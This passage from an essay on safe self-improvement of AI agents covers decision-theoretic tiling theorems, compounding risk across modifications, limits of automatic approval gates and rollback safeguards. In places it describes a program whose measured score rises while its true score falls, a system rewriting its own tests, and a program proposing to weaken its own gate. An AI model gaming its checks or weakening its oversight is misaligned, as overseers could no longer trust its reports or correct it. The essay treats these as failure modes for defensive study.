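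Dai corrected this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

policy = the policy π with the highest expected utility, given that the agent's entire policy is π

This version compares all four combinations of buttons and presses green twice.

### Three theorems about tiling

Demski and colleagues ask when agents of these two kinds would want to modify themselves. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given a particular set of possible modifications, it doesn't prefer to modify that self. They describe their three results as mathematical sketches.

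The result for UDT 1.1 assumes policy fairness, meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves. This rules out worlds where an agent gets a lower payoff for being written in the wrong programming language, or a higher payoff simply for rewriting itself. Under this assumption, any policy that includes self-modification is worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without it, so an agent that uses UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

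Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision, so the result doesn't satisfy Vinge's principle. Real agents also can't plan this way. With 2^240 possible lists of orders and only two possible schedules for each, the scheduling program would have to compare 2^(2^240) policies.

An agent that uses UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, so trust matters here. The theorem for this agent keeps the assumption of policy fairness and adds policy coordination, which says that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good when considered separately. This rules out the red and green button problem, where pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green looks worse in each round. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly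 prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself only because they assumed its decisions are good, not because of how it decides.

Their last theorem replaces both assumptions with five narrower ones.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation, and can't force further modifications | Redesigning the whole agent, or a chain of rewrites |
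| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing a response in advance is worth the same as acting identically now and having that response anyway | Rewards or penalties for the modification itself |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects the later choice that its own search picks out to be worth at least as much as the best one it could name | Fear that its search will miss something |
| Action coordination | The later action that looks best separately also belongs to the best pair of actions | The red and green buttons |
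| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will decide by UDT 1.0 | Fear that it will malfunction |

Suppose that on Monday the scheduling program could force itself to restock the depot on Tuesday if stocks are low. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. By fine-grained fairness, forcing this response is worth the same as having it without being forced.
2. That can't be worth more than the best possible pair of a Monday action and a Tuesday response.
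3. By faith in joint argmax, the program expects to do at least as well as that pair if it makes the Tuesday choice that its search for the best pair picks out.
4. By action coordination, it will pick the same response on Tuesday by looking only for the best Tuesday action.
5. It knows that it will decide this way, so it gains nothing by forcing itself on Monday.

This result respects Vinge's principle, because the program doesn't have to predict what it will do on Tuesday. But its estimate of how good Tuesday's choice will be must be at least as high as if it had already worked out the best response. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The program must also reason about its own probabilities. Christiano and colleagues' framework might make this reasoning consistent, but the framework can't be run on a real computer.

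### An attempt to do without omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed manuscript that appeared online in 2026, tries to weaken the assumption called "faith in joint argmax". This assumption comes close to logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. The manuscript lets the agent misjudge its later choice by some amount ε. The agent might then prefer to modify itself, but the strength of that preference is at most ε, because the other steps of the proof don't enlarge the error. If the agent faces similar decisions repeatedly and learns from them, its average error approaches zero.

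The average error rate can approach zero even if the errors never stop. Suppose the program makes a serious error on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 days it has made 100 errors, an average of one every 100 days, and after a million days it has made 1,000, an average of one every 1,000 days. That pattern may be acceptable for delivery routes, but a single error could make an agent accept a modification it can't undo.

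The manuscript's results require other conditions to replace the missing knowledge. One option is branch independence, which means that the agent's action in one situation gives no information about its action in another. This is a strong assumption for an agent that reasons the same way in both. Without it, the agent can settle for the best result within a restricted class of situations, or commit to trying every combination of actions endlessly, though less and less often. It can explore without irreversible changes by acting as the modified version would. But an agent that decides only once can't explore this way, and Mara decides only once about the full treatment. The manuscript also keeps the limit on self-modification, and its results don't cover a successor with a separate reasoning system.

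### Objections to being updateless

The most obvious objection is that an updateless agent hands over $10 when it knows it will get nothing back. Someone who can commit beforehand has good reason to, but it is less clear that someone who first thinks about the problem after the coin lands heads should act as if she had committed. Similarly, a defender of causal decision theory can say that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for choosing irrationally. It could then be rational to become a one-boxer even if taking one box is irrational.

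Another difficulty is the choice of prior. Demski and colleagues concede that the prior is "terrible" for an agent with limited computing power. A logical inductor can begin with almost any beliefs, because it hasn't yet had time to compute. Acting on what it would have wanted at that point would be like Mara keeping commitments she would have made as a newborn.

They hope that such an agent could ignore its early beliefs unless it had a reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees 100 practice tosses. If all 100 land heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 101/102, or about 0.99. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, a policy of paying is worth about −$8.92, so even an updateless agent refuses. It pays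 only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. But if the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses, the agent pays however many heads it has seen. Nobody has yet worked out how to apply this idea to what an agent learns by thinking rather than by observing.

An agent can also be wrong about actions it is certain it won't take. A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a choice between a sure 5 and a 90% chance of 10, which is worth 9 on average. The agent can take the 5 without violating Christiano and colleagues' rule. Since it is certain that it won't take the gamble, the rule doesn't constrain its beliefs about what would happen if it did, so it may believe that it would probably get nothing and never find out that this is wrong.

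### What the theorems offer a real agent

The theorems show that, under their assumptions, an agent has no wish to modify itself. They take the agent's goals as given and don't show that an enhancement would be safe. The modifications in the last theorem only fix particular responses in advance, whereas an enhancement improves the process that produces responses.

Mara also doesn't meet the assumptions. She is interested in the treatment because she thinks her search for good decisions misses some of the best ones, which faith in joint argmax rules out. She can't be certain how she will decide afterwards either, so she can't get a value for *p* from any of these results.

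The theorems may be more useful to the program's engineers for diagnosing problems. If the program asks for a new way of deciding, they can check which assumption has failed. Perhaps a neighbouring program penalises it for how it reasons, or the program has good evidence that its own search is unreliable. If two of its decisions work against each other, as with the red and green buttons, the engineers could have it make those two together and leave the rest of its decision-making unchanged.

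## Approving a series of changes: tests, error rates and ways back

Suppose the clinic divides Mara's treatment into doses, and each dose keeps her goals intact with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. Then:

chance that her goals survive *n* doses = 0.99^*n*

After 50 doses, the chance is about 0.605, just above the 0.6 she needs. The 51st dose lowers it to 0.599. If Mara only asks whether the next dose is 99% safe, she will never find a reason to stop.

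Each step in a longer series must be much more reliable. Over a billion steps, the failure rate per step would have to stay below about 5 in 10 billion. To establish this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need almost 6 billion trials in a row without a failure. This is why Fallenstein told Steinhardt that ordinary care wouldn't be enough for a mind making billions of changes to itself.

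Mara can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. Suppose each of 50 doses adds 0.8 to the value of her life, raising it from 60 to 100 if her goals survive. The first dose is worth 0.99 × 60.8 = 60.2, so she should take it. After 25 doses her life is worth 80, and another dose would be worth 0.99 × 80.8 = 79.99, so she should stop. Each dose adds the same small amount, but she has more to lose each time. Before she starts, a plan to take 25 doses is worth 62.2 to her, and a plan to take all 50 is worth 60.5.

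### Correlated errors and corrections

Failures are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the treatment suits Mara's brain, making each dose 99.9% safe, and a 0.1 chance that it doesn't, making each dose only 90.9% safe. The first dose is still 99% safe on average, but her goals now have a 0.86 chance of surviving all 50. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the treatment doesn't suit her, so if the early doses leave her goals intact, the later ones are probably safe too.

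Harmful changes are more likely to be approved when reviewers' mistakes are correlated. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they miss the same changes, 10% will get past both, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Correction can make a long series much safer. If tests after each dose catch 90% of the failures in time to reverse them, the failure rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Mara's chance would then drop below 0.6 at the 511th dose instead of the 51st. But repeating the same tests may not reduce the rate further, because they will probably miss the same failures again.

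### Agents that choose almost perfectly

An agent that judges the future by its present goals and always chooses the best option loses nothing by being able to modify itself. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent has one of four slight imperfections.

| Imperfection | Greatest possible loss as the agent keeps modifying itself |
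|---|---|
| It chooses options slightly worse than the best | Grows exponentially until nothing is left |
| Its goals are slightly wrong | Stays the same |
| Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong | Stays the same |
| It cares too little about the future | Stays the same |

The exponential growth comes from discounting, which means giving less weight to later results. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a loss at step *t* matters to the agent now only γ^(*t*−1) times as much as an immediate one. An agent that tolerates errors worth up to ε now could therefore accept a much larger loss later:

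greatest loss at step *t* = ε ÷ γ^(*t*−1), until everything is lost

Suppose the agent can earn at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so its whole future is worth at most 10. Everything from the 45th step onwards is now worth at most 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097. If the agent tolerates errors of 0.1, it might replace itself with a version that works perfectly for 44 steps and then does nothing. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 would postpone this danger only to the 67th step.

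An agent that chooses perfectly protects whatever goals it has, so errors in those goals don't compound in this way. If its score for each step is wrong by up to 0.05, it loses at most 2 × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 out of 10, however long it runs. It would lose as much if it couldn't modify itself.

These are worst cases, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. The agent also never loses more than 0.1 by its own measure. The loss matters to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does, perhaps because they made the agent discount the future only to keep its calculations manageable.

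### Why no automatic gate is perfect

A gate that accepted every real improvement and nothing else would prevent these losses. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can do this for all possible programs. Their proof uses a very simple score, which is 1 if the program eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

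Suppose the current program scores 0, and the gate always reaches a decision. Someone proposes a replacement that works like this:

1. It runs the gate on its own code to find out whether the gate would accept it. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)
2. If the gate would accept it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate would reject it, it outputs 1.

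The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the replacement. If it accepts, the replacement scores 0 and isn't an improvement. If it rejects, the replacement scores 1 and is an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. They add an explicit example of a proposal that defeats the gate. They also show that an easier task is impossible. No search can always find an improvement in a list that contains one, because the list can include a program that is an improvement only if the search doesn't choose it.

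Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case, because trying all the possible tosses and taking the majority verdict would give an ordinary gate that was always right. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists.

The theorem doesn't rule out safe or useful gates. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and a gate that accepts only proven improvements is useful even though it misses some good ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

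The guarantees hold again if the engineers limit how long they run each program and how many proposals they consider. The gate can then run every proposal up to the time limit and accept one that scores higher than the current program. The self-referring program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the time limit.

### When the measured score rises and the true one falls

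The gate's guarantee now covers only what a program does within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong over several updates. Suppose the scheduling program faces ten test problems, and the gate counts only correct answers that arrive within a minute. The original program solves all ten, but slowly. Each new version solves one more problem quickly and gets one more wrong.

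| Version | Right within a minute | Right but slower | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every version, and none is trying to deceive it. The engineers could detect the decline by occasionally running the tests with a much longer time limit. Nobody yet knows how fast the true score could fall if the program learned when these longer tests were run.

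### Immediate gains and the ability to keep learning

A change can also raise an agent's score now but make it worse at learning later. Suppose the scheduling program predicts demand for blood from last year's records, and each modification adds a rule for a special case. With enough rules, it could match the recorded demand on all 365 days and still be useless for predicting future demand.

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) analyse this conflict using a measure of flexibility called the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases for which a family of prediction rules can fit every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. They prove that an agent can be sure of learning from a limited amount of data, whatever the data's source, only if the set of all rules it could ever adopt has a limited VC dimension. Limiting each version separately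 isn't enough, because the agent also uses the data to choose among versions.

They propose that each change pass two tests:

- **Performance:** the new version must beat the old one on separate data by more than the possible measurement error, plus a safety margin.
- **Flexibility:** the new version must belong to a family of rules that the engineers chose beforehand and whose VC dimension is limited.

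Suppose the old version's measured error rate is 12%, any measurement could be off by up to 1 percentage point, and the new version must be better by a margin of at least 1 point. The old version's true error rate could be as low as 11%, and the new version's could be 1 point higher than measured. The new version must therefore score 9% or less to ensure that its true rate is at most 10%. If the true error rate starts at 20% and the best possible rate is 5%, the gate can accept at most 15 such improvements.

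The engineers can use the same test data for many changes, but only if they set the thresholds before seeing the data. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and that the agent can't weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues concede that they haven't solved the problem of protecting the gate.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest in a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), that a gate should also reject changes that make an agent too hard to correct. They trained a small classifier beyond a set limit and then gave it a fixed set of corrections. The extra training barely changed its accuracy, from 91.7% to 91.5%, but the corrections improved it about 12% less than they improved a version that had stopped at the limit. This is weak evidence, because the improvements were tiny and varied a lot between runs. Mara's friends could try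 something similar by explaining a mistake to her after each dose and checking whether she still corrects similar mistakes.

### Comparing the safeguards

No safeguard catches every kind of failure.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Problems that appear early | Harm that appears only when changes combine | A check after every step |
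| Trial on a copy | Faults that appear in the test | Anything the test leaves out | Computing time, and Mara can't do it |
| A way back | Faults found after approval | Damage already done to others | Keeping an old version ready |
| Comparison with the original | Slow decline over many changes | Faults the original already had | Some improvements that the old tests undervalue |
| Outside judges | Faults the successor overlooks or hides | Blind spots they share with it | Time and money |
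| Commitments made beforehand | Standards that slip as the agent changes | Situations nobody foresaw | Freedom to act on a good new reason |
| Delay | Slow side effects and passing enthusiasm | Harm that takes longer than the wait | Benefits lost while waiting |

Dividing a change into small steps does little by itself to make it safer. If the full treatment gives Mara's goals a 70% chance of surviving, dividing it into 50 doses that each give them a 99.3% chance still leaves the overall chance at about 70%. She benefits from the division only if someone checks her goals between doses and can stop the treatment.

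Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a large decline, as when many slowdowns of 1% add up to a program that takes twice as long. Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that didn't limit the rate of bad approvals. Rules that limited this rate controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes.

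Being able to return to a safer version helps only if that version is actually chosen. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* describes experiments in which language models repeatedly edited programs that had to check for permission before acting. Some of the edited programs saved time by remembering an earlier permission. This was safe until the rules changed so that someone else could withdraw the permission without the program noticing. In 22 of 48 series of edits, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of that program's old test score, even though a correct one was available in the archive. Retesting the archive under the new rules removed all 22 failures on the main tests, but new combinations of events still exposed three unsafe programs.

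Rejecting a new version doesn't make the current one safe. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests, so keeping the current program left an unsafe one running. Restoring the original made the system safe in all 14 cases. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. After six rounds of editing, 14 of 42 failed programs were still unsafe when the editor started from the failed version, compared with only one when it started from the original. The size of this advantage depended on which language model did the editing.

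Restoring the old code may not undo everything. If a faulty scheduling program had already sent vans to the wrong hospitals, restoring the old one would not help much. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends that rollback tests also cover an agent's memory, tools, permissions and queued actions. The survey also reports that when a system rewrote its own tests, its results could stay good while its performance on sealed tests got worse. Using outside tests to decide which changes to accept reduced the number of things that stopped working.

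### Binding oneself beforehand

Mara may also need protection from her own later decisions. If she resets the pass mark before each dose, she will already be partly changed most times she does so, and her approval will be weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses how people restrict their future choices to deal with this kind of problem. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas.

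Elster distinguishes binding oneself from merely resolving to act well. To bind herself, a person must set up something outside her own mind that makes the later choice harder or impossible. Mara could write down the pass marks and the maximum number of doses, then arrange for the clinic to supply each dose only if a friend agrees. The friend would need less justification to withhold the next dose than to order a reversal, because withholding it leaves the successor as she is.

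A commitment can also prevent a good decision. The enhanced Mara might discover that a test is faulty and be unable to change it. Mara could allow for this by letting two outsiders revise a test after a waiting period, provided they hear the argument for the change from someone other than her enhanced self.

Waiting between doses gives slow side effects time to appear, but it makes the course longer. Suppose half of all failures become visible within a month and half of the rest in each month after that, and the clinic can reverse a failure only if it notices it before the next dose. If Mara waits a month after each of 50 doses, the chance that her goals survive rises from 0.605 to 0.78, and the course takes just over four years. Waiting three months raises the chance to 0.94, but the course then takes twelve and a half years. She might do better to wait longer only after doses that affect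 something new.

### A procedure with stopping rules

An agent could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. Before the first change, write down the tests, the pass marks, the acceptable total risk and the maximum number of proposals. Give someone else control over them.
2. Keep the original version and check that it can take over.
3. Consider one small change at a time, and state beforehand what it should improve.
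4. Try it on a copy if possible. Have outsiders run sealed tests that compare it with both the current version and the original, and check that it still responds to correction.
5. If it passes, use it on a small scale for a fixed period before relying on it.
6. Retest the current version and the fallback regularly, including after any change in their surroundings. Sometimes use much longer tests.

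The agent should stop accepting changes if it reaches the limit on proposals or if the likely gain from another change is less than the chance of harm multiplied by what it could lose. If the current version fails a test, the agent should return to an earlier version that passes now, and pause if there is none. It should never approve a change to the gate itself.

*RegenHarness* (2026) describes a design for robots that revise their own settings. Each revision must pass a fixed set of tests, improve a measure chosen beforehand and be authorised. The robot switches to the revision only between missions, and returns to the last accepted version if the release fails.

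The original scheduling program scores 72 a day and delivers 98% of urgent orders on time. To apply the procedure, its engineers could test each new version over ten days at a time, so that it can't gain by emptying the depot, and require its on-time rate to stay within 1 percentage point of the original's. Suppose they expect about 1 proposal in 20 to be harmful, and their tests missed 5 of the 100 harmful changes they planted. The chance that a proposal is harmful and still passes is then about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they allow 20 proposals, the total risk is at most 5%, even if the errors are correlated.

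The first proposal is a faster search. It raises the score to 76, with 97.6% of urgent orders on time, and passes. In the second, the program saves each hospital's blood storage capacity instead of requesting it every morning. This raises the score to 78, with 97.2% on time, and also passes. The third raises the score to 80, but only 96.5% of urgent orders are on time. The engineers reject it because that rate, though only 0.7 percentage points below the previous version's, is 1.5 percentage points below the original's.

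A month later, two hospitals lose some of their refrigerators. The current version fails its regular retest because it still sends them blood they can't store. The version with only the faster search checks their storage every morning and passes, so the engineers return to it. They also have the program base its next proposals on the original code. If no version had passed, human dispatchers would have taken over, because pausing blood deliveries would harm patients.

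The program next proposes halving the number of test days to save computing time. This would change the gate, so the decision goes to the engineers, who refuse. The fifth proposal would raise the score from 76 to 76.1. If a harmful change could reduce the score to zero, the expected loss is 0.0025 × 76.1, or about 0.19 a day, which is more than the gain of 0.1. The engineers turn it down, and since the program has no better proposal, they end the series with 15 of the 20 proposals unused.
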